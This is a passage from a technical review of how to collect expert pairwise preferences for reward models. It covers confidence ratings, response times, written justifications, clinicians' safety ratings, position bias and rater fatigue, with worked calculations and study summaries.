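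Confidence also helps when combining votes on a single pair. Suppose two experts who are right 60% of the time choose B, and a third who is right 90% of the time chooses A. If their errors are independent, the odds in favour of A are 9/(1.5 × 1.5) = 4 to 1, so A has an 80% probability of being better, even though the majority chose B. If the third expert is overconfident and actually right only 75% of the time, the probability falls to 57%.

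### How well experts know when they are right

The most direct evidence comes from *How accurate are examiners’ judgments of script quality?* (Gill and Bramley, 2008). Examiners saw pairs of history or physics exam scripts that had received similar marks, with the marks removed. They said which grade each script deserved, which script was better, and how confident they were. In both subjects, their "very confident" judgements matched the original marking more often than their other judgements did.

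Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, found a similar pattern among 171 neuroscience experts, from doctoral students to faculty. Each expert saw two versions of a research abstract and had to pick the one whose result hadn't been altered. They were right 63.4% of the time, and more often when they were more confident. Luo and colleagues call the experts "calibrated", but they mean only that accuracy rose with confidence, which would be true even if experts who said they were 90% sure were right only 70% of the time.

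Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, tested whether confidence helps when combining experts' judgements with those of language models. In their logistic regression, each judge's input is positive if the judge chose one abstract and negative if they chose the other, and its size is the judge's confidence. Setting every confidence to 1 made the combined predictions less accurate. This removed the language models' confidence as well as the experts', so the drop in accuracy may not be due to losing the experts' ratings. In a second task, classifying blurry photographs, teams of people and machines did equally well without confidence.

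Journal editors' confidence was much less informative. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026), 48 editors and editorial board members in management research read short research pitches and guessed which of four journal tiers had published the paper behind each one. On a five-point scale, their confidence averaged 3.58 when they were right and 3.46 when they were wrong. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.056 over 384 ratings, which is consistent with no relationship or a weak one. The editors rated single pitches without seeing methods or results, and Gong and colleagues report almost no agreement among their human judges beyond chance. When experts have so little to go on, their confidence can hardly separate good judgments from bad ones.

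A project should therefore measure how reliable its "very confident" verdicts are by checking how often a second expert agrees with them. Suppose the second expert is right 82% of the time, as in the earlier calculation from GDPval, and errors are independent. If 76% of the very confident verdicts match the second expert's, about 91% of them are right, since (0.76 − 0.18)/(0.82 − 0.18) = 0.91. With only 25 such verdicts, however, the 76% has a standard error of nearly nine percentage points.

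Experts may also differ in how sure they must be to choose "very confident". *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) found similar differences in how people graded the strength of their preferences between screen designs. With few verdicts per expert, a project can compare ratings only within each person, for example by giving more weight to the half of the verdicts that each expert was surer about.

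### Preferences made up on the spot

Some judges may not have a preference until someone asks. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues distinguish people who have no view and answer only because the task requires it from people who form a preference on the spot, based on whatever comes to mind, and might form a different one next time. The paper cites a classic survey study in which many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political questions months apart, and experiments in which people chose A over B but rated B higher.

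Ghafouri and colleagues looked for this in AI training data by examining 44 cases from PRISM in which one person had rated the same chatbot answer at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One annotator rated a reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The team attributed 57% of the cases to having no preference and 32% to constructed preferences. These shares don't show how common either problem is, because the researchers selected the cases for inconsistency. The classification also depended on the content. A greeting gives no basis for a preference, so they classified inconsistent ratings of a greeting as having no preference.

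Changing the wording gives better evidence of construction. In another dataset, 100 annotators rated how harmful requests were, including three pairs of requests that had the same meaning but different wording. In 16.7% of cases, a person's two ratings for a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to one request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to the other. These annotators were also non-specialists rating single items.

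A plain retest cannot show whether an expert has a weak preference or none. Here are two explanations of the 68% agreement in the memory study, again assuming no ties:

| Explanation | Same choice twice | Same choice three times | Two choices each way in four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| On every pair, people choose their usual side 80% of the time | 68% | 52% | 15% |
| People have firm preferences on 36% of pairs and toss a coin on the rest | 68% | 52% | 24% |

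The explanations first differ in the fourth round, and the difference is so small that telling them apart would take a hundred or more pairs, too many for any project with scarce experts.

The distinction matters little if the changes are random, because random changes only add noise. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a person who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that may be worth training on. Their stronger objection is that answers can change with the wording or order of the items, which produces bias. A project can test for this by changing one of these features in half of the repeated pairs and leaving the other half unchanged. If experts change their answers more often on the altered pairs, the feature is affecting their verdicts.

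A retest also doesn't show whether experts understand the question in the same way. An engineer who always takes "better" to mean "cheaper" will have excellent retest agreement. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were, then rated some pairs again after a delay with the order reversed. Their ratings changed by an average of only 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale, but the correlation between different annotators' ratings of similarity in meaning was just 0.445.

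Comparing retest agreement with inter-rater agreement can therefore help distinguish random errors from lasting differences in criteria. If experts share the same criteria and make only random errors, they should agree with each other about as often as with themselves. If they agree with each other 71% of the time but with themselves 90% of the time, their criteria probably differ, although some may be repeating a verdict they remember. As with second opinions, a few repeated pairs can reveal only large differences.

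### Response time as a substitute for asking

People tend to decide faster when they have a clear preference, so software could in principle infer preference strength from a clock. The drift-diffusion model, from psychology, describes how. The judge's evidence starts at zero and drifts towards the better item at a speed equal to the utility gap g, with random fluctuations along the way. The judge chooses A when the evidence reaches a barrier at +a, or B when it reaches −a. If choosing A counts as +1 and choosing B as −1, then

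mean choice = tanh(ag)

mean time = a tanh(ag) / g

mean choice / mean time = g / a

The probability of choosing A is σ(2ag), so with a = 1 the model gives the same choice probabilities as a Bradley–Terry model with a reward gap of 2g.

| Utility gap g (a = 1) | Chance of choosing A | Mean choice | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.462 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.762 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.964 | 0.48 |
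| 3 | 99.8% | 0.995 | 0.33 |

When the gap grows from 2 to 3, the choices barely change, but the mean response time falls by almost a third. Response time is therefore most useful for pairs with an obvious winner, where choices alone give little information about the size of the gap.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, divided the mean choice by the mean time for each pair and fitted a linear model to the results. They then fitted a diffusion model to each participant in three datasets of real choices and response times, and used it to simulate new answers. For a fixed amount of participant time, their method found the best option more reliably than a method that used only choices. Concentrating on pairs with weak preferences did worse, partly because those pairs take longer, which is the same trade-off as in the earlier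 calculation of information per minute.

A reward model usually sees each pair only once, so it has to estimate the mean time, and errors in that estimate carry over into the gap. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, designed a loss that largely cancels them:

loss = (Y − (T − t)r₀ − rt)²

Here Y is the choice, T the observed time, t the estimated mean time, r₀ a rough first estimate of the gap, and r the gap to be learned. Suppose the true gap is 2, so the mean time is 0.48, but the estimated mean time is 0.40. Dividing the mean choice, 0.964, by 0.40 gives a gap of 2.41. With a first estimate of r₀ = 1.8, the average new loss is smallest at r = (0.964 − 0.082 × 1.8)/0.40 = 2.04.

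In the experiments, this loss recovered rewards more accurately than choices alone, including for pairs of AI-generated images. The image experiment used actual images, but an existing reward model supplied the preferences, and a diffusion model of decision-making generated all the choices and response times. The results show the method works when people behave as the diffusion model assumes.

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, make a weaker assumption, that one person's faster choices tend to reflect stronger preferences. Their method ranks each annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give larger gaps to the faster ones. For two comparisons, with a gap of s₁ on the faster and s₂ on the slower,

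loss = −log[e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + 1)] − log[e^(s₂) / (e^(s₂) + 1)]

If the gap is 1.7 on the faster comparison and 0.5 on the slower one, the loss is 0.87. If the gaps are swapped, the loss is 1.76. The Bradley–Terry loss is 0.64 in both cases. With simulated response times, the method matched the Bradley–Terry model using 61 to 83% of the data.

Kaufmann and colleagues also tried real response times from the crowdworkers and other annotators who produced MultiPref, but these did not help. The table shows how the RewardBench 2 score changed when the method ranked comparisons by other signals.

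| Signal of strength | Change from Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|
| Stated strength, "slight" or "clear" | +0.6 points, not statistically significant |
| Agreement among the four annotators | +3.0 points |

They suggest that response time failed because the annotators also had to grade strength, rate separate qualities and write justifications, all of which lengthened the recorded times. Agreement did better, but it requires four verdicts per pair, and few expert projects can collect that many.

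This problem is worse in long expert tasks, because most of the recorded time is spent reading. Suppose an expert reads for an average of 50 minutes, with a standard deviation of 10, then takes 4 minutes to decide on a clear pair or 10 on a close one. If reading times are normally distributed, the expert finishes the clear pair faster only about 66% of the time. A 15-minute phone call during the clear pair could also reverse the order.

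Reading time also compresses the estimated gaps. If it adds 5 units to both mean times in the diffusion model, gaps of 2 and 3 produce nearly equal estimates of 0.176 and 0.187. Li and colleagues found that ignoring this extra time made little difference, but they assumed it was constant for each person. Sawarni and colleagues note that it may depend on the text in language tasks. A project could ask experts to click when they finish reading, but many will form a view while they read. An expert may also decide quickly because they skimmed, or slowly because they found a decisive error on page 40.

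Response times still show what each comparison costs, but asking the expert is a more direct way to learn preference strength or confidence.

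## Asking for reasons: written justifications and separate safety ratings

An expert who has just compared two long documents knows why one is better, but that knowledge is lost if the project records only the verdict. The project can collect the reasons as free text or as ratings on named criteria, such as accuracy and safety. Two large datasets help show the benefit of this extra work. In HelpSteer2, crowdworkers justified their verdicts in writing. On a medical platform called MOOVE, clinicians chose between two answers and also rated each one.

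### Training a model on written justifications

The HelpSteer2 annotators wrote their justifications in a free-text box with very little guidance, and the justifications averaged four sentences. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues used this text to train a language model they call a Pairwise Justifier, which reads a request and two answers, writes a comparison in the annotators' style, and ends by naming the better answer. They then changed one part of the training data at a time and measured accuracy on RewardBench.

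| Training text | Overall | Chat-Hard | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to three full justifications per pair | 88.1 | 82.2 | 84.9 |
| Only one justification per pair | 86.1 | 71.7 | 87.2 |
| No extra copies with the two answers swapped | 86.8 | 76.1 | 86.0 |
| Statement of the winner, without the explanation | 88.4 | 78.7 | 85.3 |
| Verdict alone | 90.0 | 80.0 | 90.9 |

The model trained on the verdict alone did best overall, mostly because of its six-point lead on Reasoning, which contains maths and code. The model trained on full justifications scored 2.2 points higher on Chat-Hard, where the model has to tell a very good answer from a good one. Chat-Hard is the category closest to the annotators' own task, but the difference could be due to chance.

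A model that writes its reasons first bases its verdict on them, so a wrong reason can lead to a wrong verdict. Comments about clarity and completeness also give a model little practice in checking calculations. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues suggest that verdicts may be more effective than people's explanations at helping a model learn why an answer is better. They add that their data covered only about 6,600 general requests, and that more structured justifications might give a different result.

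Using only one justification per pair lowered the score to 86.1, and a project with one expert per pair would have only one. The ordinary reward models trained on the same pairs without justifications all scored above 91.

Models can also learn to write critiques without seeing any human ones. Wang, Zeng and colleagues used the HelpSteer3 preferences and reinforcement learning to train models that write a critique of an answer before scoring it. The best one scored 84.2% on RM-Bench and 75.1% on JudgeBench, two harder tests of reward models, compared with 82.4% and 73.7% for the best ordinary reward models. The method worked only with a starting model already trained to reason and failed with the one behind the ordinary reward models, so the gain may come partly from the starting model. Scoring an answer this way also takes more than 100 times as much computation. Still, if preferences alone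 can teach a model to write useful critiques, there is less need to pay experts to write them.

### Gains from reasons that language models wrote

Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, report large gains from adding reasons, but no person wrote them. They took 12,000 pairs from each of two public datasets and had language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters explain why the winning answer was better. They then added a term to the DPO loss:

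loss = DPO loss − γ log P(reason | question, both answers, verdict)

The new term trains the model to predict the reason given the verdict, and γ sets the term's weight. P is the product of the probabilities of the reason's words. If the model gives each of 50 words a probability of 0.2, −log P is about 80, while the DPO loss starts at 0.69, so without a small γ the model would mainly be learning to write reasons.

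On one dataset, DPO with reasons needed 3,000 pairs to win about 60% of comparisons against the same model before preference training, while ordinary DPO needed 9,000. On both datasets, the model trained with reasons eventually beat the one trained without them in more than 60% of comparisons. GPT-4o judged all the comparisons.

Several differences could explain why reasons helped here and not in HelpSteer2. A model can predict another model's prose more easily than a crowdworker's, and the reasons worked slightly better when the model being trained had written them itself. Just and colleagues' model also answers without first writing a reason, so a bad reason cannot mislead it as it answers. Finally, Just and colleagues measured the quality of a language model's answers, while Wang, Bukharin and colleagues measured how accurately a model judges answers.

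The reasons may also have introduced preferences that were not in the original comparisons. On the first dataset, answers from the model trained with reasons averaged 364 characters, compared with 2,021 for ordinary DPO. Just and colleagues observe that answers become much shorter when the reasons mention conciseness. Some of the gain could therefore come from preferences of the language model that wrote the reasons, which GPT-4o may share.

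When Just and colleagues trained a model on shuffled reasons, so that each accompanied the wrong pair, it lost 99% of comparisons with the model trained on the correct reasons. A model trained on reasons with their meaning reversed lost 87%. A project that trained on its experts' reasons would have to check them as carefully as the verdicts.

Just and colleagues also derive a bound suggesting that reasons can reduce the number of comparisons needed. The bound applies to a model that takes the reason as input when it predicts the verdict. It doesn't cover a reward model, because a reward model has to score new work that no expert has commented on.

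### What the reasons leave out

Reasons might still help a project detect bias. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues used a language model to identify the topics discussed in 6,618 of the HelpSteer2 justifications. Helpfulness came up in 77.5% and correctness in 61.4%, but only 5.9% discussed stylistic qualities, such as whether an answer was friendly, funny or persuasive. The researchers took this as a sign that their guidelines had kept annotators focused on substance.

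The 5.9% figure excludes length, which 23.6% of the justifications discussed, and formatting, which the researchers grouped with coherence. The sample also contained only one justification per pair, always from an annotator who agreed with the final label. It therefore left out dissenters, and length had often played a part in the divided pairs that Zhang and colleagues examined.

The later HelpSteer3 data shows how strongly a reward model can depend on length. RM-Bench pairs a correct answer with a copy that has a deliberate error, sometimes only one word long, and includes short and long versions of both. Wang, Zeng and colleagues tested one reward model trained on the three English-language pools and another on the multilingual pool. The table shows how often each preferred the correct answer.

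| Correct answer | Wrong answer | English model | Multilingual model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Short | 84.6% | 84.7% |
| Short | Long | 59.8% | 78.3% |
| Short | Long, with headings, bold text or lists | 54.9% | 76.7% |

Making the wrong answer longer lowered the English model's accuracy to near chance. If the reward gaps are roughly normally distributed, the extra length shifted the average gap by about 0.77 standard deviations in the English model and 0.24 in the multilingual one.

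The justifications and the length test come from different datasets, with different requests and mostly different answers, so they don't prove that annotators hid a preference for length. Together, however, they suggest that a project shouldn't rely on stated reasons to rule out bias. A reward model can learn to favour length even if every annotator is honest and unbiased. If annotators prefer more complete answers, which tend to be longer, they will truthfully write "more complete", but the model may learn to reward length because length is easier to detect than completeness. In HelpSteer3, annotators also had to consider whether code contained enough comments, and comments make code longer.

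Asking a model to write critiques doesn't reliably remove the problem either. On the RM-Bench pairs where the wrong answer is longer or more heavily formatted, the critique-writing model trained on the English pools scored 72.1%, compared with 71.1% for the ordinary reward model. When trained on the multilingual pool, the critique-writing model scored 75.1%, which was worse than the ordinary model's 80.0%.

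A controlled test is more informative than the experts' written reasons. The developer can take pairs that experts have already judged, have a language model pad the losing answer without adding content, and see whether the reward model still ranks the pair correctly. Experts only need to check briefly that the padding hasn't improved the answer.

### Clinicians' preferences and safety ratings

If experts also rate answers on named criteria, researchers can check whether the experts' preferences match their own judgements of safety. On MOOVE, clinicians compare two answers to a medical question without knowing which models wrote them. They also rate answers from −2 to 2 on criteria that include accuracy and harmlessness, where −1 or −2 means a clinically meaningful failure. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 26,804 preferences from at least 736 clinicians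 in more than 28 countries and concludes that preference is a poor proxy for safety.

Elhassan and colleagues base part of their case on a comparison of models. GPT-OSS-120B, the model clinicians preferred most, failed on harmlessness 18.0% of the time, more than any other model. Llama 3.3 70B ranked second to last in preference but failed only 6.8% of the time. However, the models answered different sets of questions. Those that can read images also had to interpret electrocardiograms, where 86.9% of answers failed on accuracy. They report a correlation of −0.61 between preference and the harmlessness failure rate, but the figures they list for 12 models give about −0.06, or almost no relationship.

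Comparisons within pairs are better evidence because the same clinician rated both answers to the same question, so differences in how strictly clinicians rate cancel out. Elhassan and colleagues had the necessary ratings for 5,168 pairs. The last column of the table leaves out pairs with equal ratings.

| Criterion | Preferred answer rated higher | Equal ratings | Preferred answer rated lower | Preferred answer rated higher, if ratings differed |
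|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% | 93% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% | 97% |

Clinicians nearly always preferred the safer and more accurate answer when the two answers' ratings differed. Elhassan and colleagues stress that the preferred answer was no safer in 46.0% of pairs and no more accurate in 39.0%, but most of those pairs were ties. A tie can mean that both answers were safe, in which case it is not a mistake to choose the clearer one.

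The true rate of conflict may be higher than 4%, because clinicians who had chosen an answer may have adjusted their ratings to match. Ratings from a second clinician who didn't know which answer the first had chosen would be a better check, although clinicians on MOOVE agreed less about accuracy than about most other criteria.

### Which features the clinicians favoured

Elhassan and colleagues also used logistic regression to test how well different features of the answers predicted the clinicians' choices. They report a pseudo-R², which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. It is easier to interpret when converted to 0.5^(1 − R²), the typical probability (a geometric mean) that the regression gave to the clinician's choice.

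| Features used | Pseudo-R² | Typical probability of the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to answer or referring the case onward | 0.0002 | 50% |
| Accuracy and harmlessness ratings | 0.551 | 73% |
| Length, clarity and completeness | 0.588 | 75% |
| All of them | 0.731 | 83% |

Elhassan and colleagues call length, clarity and completeness "surface" features and conclude that they outweigh safety. But the difference between 0.588 and 0.551 is small and has no confidence interval. Completeness is also more than a surface feature in medicine, since omitting a warning sign is dangerous. The two sets of features overlap heavily, so adding the surface features to the safety ratings raises the pseudo-R² by at most 0.18. Refusals and referrals were uncommon, so they could explain little of the variation whatever clinicians thought of them.

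The clinicians' preferred answers were longer on average, which is worrying because 49.7% of longer answers failed on harmlessness, compared with 22.6% of shorter ones. This gap may partly reflect harder cases, which may call for longer answers. Both percentages are higher than the 18.0% for the worst model in the main comparison, so the two analyses must count failures differently.

The study gives good evidence that many preferences between medical answers carry no information about which is safer, but little evidence that clinicians knowingly prefer dangerous ones. The first finding is still a problem for a reward model, because when two answers have equal safety ratings, clinicians choose on other grounds, and the model learns to reward those. Suppose it learns to add 1 point of reward for each point of harmlessness and 0.4 for every extra 100 words. An answer that is 300 words longer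 but one point less safe then gets a higher reward, since it gains 1.2 points for length and loses only 1 for harmlessness. Reinforcement learning can make such answers common even if pairs like this are rare in the experts' data.

Elhassan and colleagues propose relabelling B as the winner when a clinician prefers A but rates B higher on accuracy or harmlessness, then refitting the Bradley–Terry model. This would change at most 6.1% of the labels in the pairs they analysed. Pairs with equal safety ratings would keep their labels, so a reward model could still learn to reward length.

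Training a separate score for harmlessness would deal with this more directly. The developer could then require a minimum level of safety before any other quality counts. Separate safety ratings also identify pairs in which both answers are dangerous.

### Choosing what to ask for

A project should decide what to ask experts for based on how it will use their answers, because training a reward model, auditing the experts' work and settling disagreements require different information.

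| Format | Training | Auditing | Settling disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reason | Enough for an ordinary reward model | Auditor sees only verdicts and times | Someone has to compare the items again |
| One or two sentences | No clear gain when people write them | Reveals misreadings and careless verdicts | Points to the fact in dispute |
| Ratings on named criteria | Allows a separate score for each quality | Reveals conflicts between preference and safety | Shows which quality the experts disagree about |

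In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used written reasons only for quality control, never for training. They recruited 16 people with at least a master's degree to compare long research reports written by AI systems. At least three of them judged each of 5,651 pairs, and the guidelines suggested spending 10 to 15 minutes on a pair. For every verdict, annotators wrote one to three sentences giving the main reason. The lead annotator audited a random 2% of the finished pairs, along with every pair on which annotators had reported low confidence.

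A reason has to be specific to be useful in an audit. "Report 2 is better overall" gives an auditor nothing to check. Lv and colleagues gave their annotators an example in which one report covers two more of the requested sub-questions and the other contradicts itself on the timeline. An auditor can check both points against the reports in a few minutes.

Lv and colleagues then used the verdicts to train a model that writes weighted criteria for each question, which a language model applies to the reports. On new pairs, these criteria favoured the experts' choice 65.7% of the time, compared with 60.8% for criteria from GPT-5 and 48.8% for a fixed list of general criteria written by people, which is no better than guessing. The team did not test whether adding the experts' reasons would have improved the trained model. But the result for the fixed list suggests that it is safer to add ratings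 on a few general criteria to the overall verdict than to replace the verdict with them.

If a small expert project had the same proportions as MOOVE, 260 comparisons would include about 150 in which the two answers had different harmlessness ratings, but only about ten in which the preferred answer was less safe. Ten pairs are too few to learn how experts trade safety against other qualities, so the developer would have to decide that trade-off directly.

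### What a reason costs

Suppose an expert takes 20 minutes to reach a verdict and 3 more to write a reason. In 100 hours, the expert can make 300 comparisons without reasons or 260 with them. With 13% fewer comparisons, the standard errors of the fitted scores are about 7% larger. If a comparison takes an hour, as in GDPval, adding three minutes reduces the number of comparisons by only about 5%.

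| Plan for 100 hours | Comparisons | Written reasons |
|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 300 | 0 |
| A reason for one comparison in five | 291 | 58 |
| A reason for every comparison | 260 | 260 |

For auditing, asking for reasons on a random fifth of comparisons is probably enough. This means only nine fewer comparisons, and 58 reasons should reveal any common misunderstanding of the instructions. The software should ask for the reason only after the expert has chosen. If experts know in advance which pairs need a reason, they may read those more carefully, and the audit would then overstate the quality of the rest.

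Reasons collected to settle disagreements are different, because nobody knows in advance which pairs will need them. Suppose two experts judge each of 100 pairs and disagree on 29, as the GDPval agreement rate roughly implies. At three minutes per reason, asking for one with all 200 verdicts takes 600 minutes. Asking only for the 58 verdicts in disagreement takes 174 minutes, but the experts may have to reread the documents first. If rereading takes more than about seven minutes per verdict, asking everyone at the start takes less time. Rereading long legal or engineering documents will nearly always take longer than that, so a project should collect reasons immediately on every pair that will get a second opinion.

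### Whether giving a reason changes the verdict

Having to explain a choice could reduce noise by making experts more careful. It could also add bias by pushing them towards features that are easy to put into words, such as a missing section, and away from a sound overall impression. None of the studies described here can separate these effects, because none compared verdicts from people who had to give reasons with verdicts from those who did not. Lv and colleagues also required annotators to read both reports in full and compare them on four criteria before choosing, which could have changed the verdicts more than writing the reason did.

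If writing reasons makes experts more careful, an increase in accuracy of about two percentage points would make up for the extra time, even if nobody read the reasons. When a share 1 − a of verdicts flips at random, the information each verdict provides about a close pair is multiplied by (2a − 1)². At a = 0.82, the estimate from GDPval, this factor is 0.41. Each comparison with a reason takes 15% longer, so the factor would have to rise to 0.47, which corresponds to an accuracy of just over 84%.

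A small project couldn't detect an improvement of that size by asking for reasons on half of its pairs and comparing the two halves. Reliably detecting even an increase in inter-rater agreement from 71% to 76% would take about 1,200 pairs in each half.

Recording the verdict twice is more practical. The expert chooses, writes the reason, and can then change the choice. This adds a few seconds, and the project team can read every case where the choice changed. If most of the changes correct a misreading, writing the reason is reducing noise. If most favor the longer or more heavily formatted document, it is probably adding bias, and the team should train on the first verdicts. This test can't detect any effect of expecting to write a reason, because that would already have influenced the first choice.

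## Order, fatigue and drift over a judging session

An expert's verdict can also depend on which item they read first, how long they have been working, and what they have come to expect. Position might explain a gap in HelpSteer2, where Wang, Bukharin and colleagues report that the second response won in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, while the votes on the rest averaged to zero. More than 7,000 pairs had a winner, so chance can't explain the difference.

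The Bradley–Terry model can include position as an extra term. Issa Mattos and Martins Silva Ramos (2021), in *Bayesian Paired Comparison with the bpcs package*, describe a version that goes back to Roger Davidson and Robert Beaver in 1977. In the notation used here,

P(first item preferred) = σ(r_first − r_second + b)

A negative b favours the second item. If the responses in the two positions were equally good on average, b is about log(36.5/41.6) = −0.13, and the first of two equally good responses wins 47% of the time. This estimate is rough because combining several votes exaggerates position bias, while including pairs with an obvious winner hides it.

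However, the second responses may have been better. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of them. In the separate helpfulness ratings, the second response was rated higher in 39.3% of pairs and the first in 33.9%. But the same annotators gave those ratings with both responses in front of them, so position could have affected the ratings too. The preference for the second response was also concentrated in the mildest grade. Annotators judged the second response "slightly better" in 18.5% of pairs and the first in 14.8%, while the two stronger grades together favoured the second in 23.1% and the first in 21.7%. A real difference in quality should show up at least as clearly in the stronger grades, so some annotators may have favoured the second response when they could hardly tell the two apart. Showing the same pairs in both orders would settle whether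 position affected their choices.

### Random and fixed positions

A reward model scores one item at a time, and its input does not include the item's position. It can learn position bias only if position correlates with a feature of the items, such as the style of the system that wrote them. The table shows the fitted gap between a new system and an old one when b = −0.13.

| Position of the new system's answers | Fitted gap if the true gap is 0 | Fitted gap if the true gap is 1 |
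|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Always second | 0.13 | 1.13 |
| Always first | −0.13 | 0.87 |

With random placement, the order effect helps each system as often as it hurts, so it only adds noise. If the new system's answers always come second, they get a bonus of 0.13 that more comparisons won't remove. By the formula from the first section, optimising at β = 10 would turn an even split between the two styles into 79% for the new system's style. A project that always shows the human expert's version first could have the same problem.

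A small project can't estimate the order effect b precisely enough to subtract it. With 60 comparisons, the standard error of b is at least 0.26, twice the effect size of 0.13, and detecting an effect that small reliably would take about 1,800 comparisons. The project can instead put each system first in exactly half of its pairs, which requires no extra comparisons.

### Hours of judging

*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) studied 360 specialists who judge mammograms for hours, using images from 1,069,566 women in England. Two of the specialists read each woman's images independently, at their own pace, and took breaks when they chose. The table shows how their work changed after a break of at least 20 minutes.

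| Women examined since the break | Share recalled for further tests | Average time per woman |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4.66% | 73.7 seconds |
| 100th | 3.69% | 60.6 seconds |
| 200th | 3.24% | 55.1 seconds |

The specialists became faster and raised fewer false alarms as they read more cases, and Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found no loss in cancer detection. To check whether the easier cases had come later, the researchers looked at batches that the two specialists had read in opposite orders. Both still sped up and recalled fewer women as they went on.

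The finding on cancer detection is uncertain. The odds ratio for each five additional women was 0.998, with an interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. Compounded over 200 women, that interval allows anything from a fall of about 21% in the odds of detecting a cancer to a rise of 3%. A Norwegian study that the paper cites found that false alarms fell by 19% and detected cancers by 5% over the first 100 cases.

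Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think the specialists became less willing to recall a woman, without becoming better or worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue. Like the eye specialists' different cut points, such a shift mostly cancels in a pairwise comparison because it applies to both items. It doesn't cancel in a separate safety rating or a "both are bad" vote, where the expert judges each item against a standard.

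Performance seems to be worse in very long shifts. The review *Fatigue in radiology* describes a study of ten trainee radiologists who worked more than ten hours at a stretch. Major discrepancies between their preliminary reports and the final ones rose from 1% to 2% in the last two hours. A second study of 2.9 million examinations also found more major discrepancies late in shifts and on busy days. Both studies observed radiologists during ordinary work, so the cases that arrived late may also have been harder.

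Examiners have been studied less closely in this respect. *Marking consistency over time*, from the examination board AQA, cites evidence that examiners' leniency stays fairly stable. It describes the belief that their accuracy declines over the two or three weeks of marking as anecdotal.

None of these experts compared long documents in pairs. The nearest case is *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), in which seven students of English and psychology each judged 60 pairs of stories of about 500 words. Their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair, and each kept a steady pace. Three reported fatigue. One of them thought it would have changed their answers, and the other two said "maybe". Their steady pace doesn't rule out a decline in their judgement, which would have been hard to detect because any two students agreed only 53.9% of the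 time, close to chance.

### Fatigue and the design of the task

The form of the question may affect how quickly people tire. In *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation*, Du (2025) divided 15 professional annotators into three groups of five. The first group picked a winner, the second used a five-point scale, and the third set sliders for how much they supported and opposed each response. Du reports that quality declined by 0.08 per hour in the first group, 0.06 in the second and 0.03 in the third.

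These figures are weak evidence. Du doesn't define "quality" or give error bars, and with five people in a group, one careless annotator could produce the whole difference. The slider group took 38 seconds per pair, while the group that only picked a winner took 45. Setting four sliders should take longer than making one choice, so the groups may have differed in more than the format.

A more modest remedy is to ask for fewer judgements at a time. *The urban right to AI* (2026) describes a project in which members of the public compared images of public spaces on six criteria. Showing all six at once tired them, so the organisers showed only three criteria, chosen at random, for each pair.

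Group averages can also hide a sharp decline in one person's accuracy. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examines crowd workers who each labelled 200 images and were right 94.9% of the time on average. One was nearly perfect for about 120 images, then became much less accurate. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three annotators labelled seven batches of text. Two of them increasingly gave the same label several times in a row, most often in the batches where agreement fell fastest.

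### How one item affects the next

An expert may also judge an item differently because of what came before it. In *Serial dependence in the perceptual judgments of radiologists* (Manassi, Ghirardo and colleagues, 2021), thirteen radiologists saw a simulated lesion on a mammogram for half a second, then adjusted a shape to match it, 255 times each. On average, the previous lesion pulled their perception of the current one 13% towards itself. Untrained students showed a similar pull, so expertise did not appear to reduce the effect.

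The pull lasted more than ten seconds and occurred only between similar lesions in nearby places. It may matter for images that experts judge at a glance, but an expert who spends 20 minutes on each pair of reports has much more time to form a fresh view. The risk is greater if the same document appears in two consecutive pairs, as in AQA's adaptive sessions.

With longer texts, the effect can go the other way. An annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that after several highly subjective texts in a row, they scored the next text as less subjective than they otherwise might have.

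People also need to see a few items before they know what range of quality to expect. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022) had 240 crowd workers score the same five items, with two workers for each of the 120 possible orders. The two worst items scored lower when they came late, and the best scored somewhat higher. Early scores were closer together, perhaps because workers were saving extreme scores for later items. Experts who grade preference strength may do the same, so a project should start them with a few practice pairs that span the quality range and exclude those pairs from the data.

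### The "rater state" audit

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that raters under prolonged strain come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. If a share f of verdicts comes from raters in that state, and the state raises their chance of choosing the comforting answer by δ, the overall chance rises by fδ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, an evenly split pair becomes 53 to 47, which gives the comforting answer a reward advantage of 0.12. That is about as large as the possible position effect in HelpSteer2, but swapping positions wouldn't remove it, because it depends on what the answers say.

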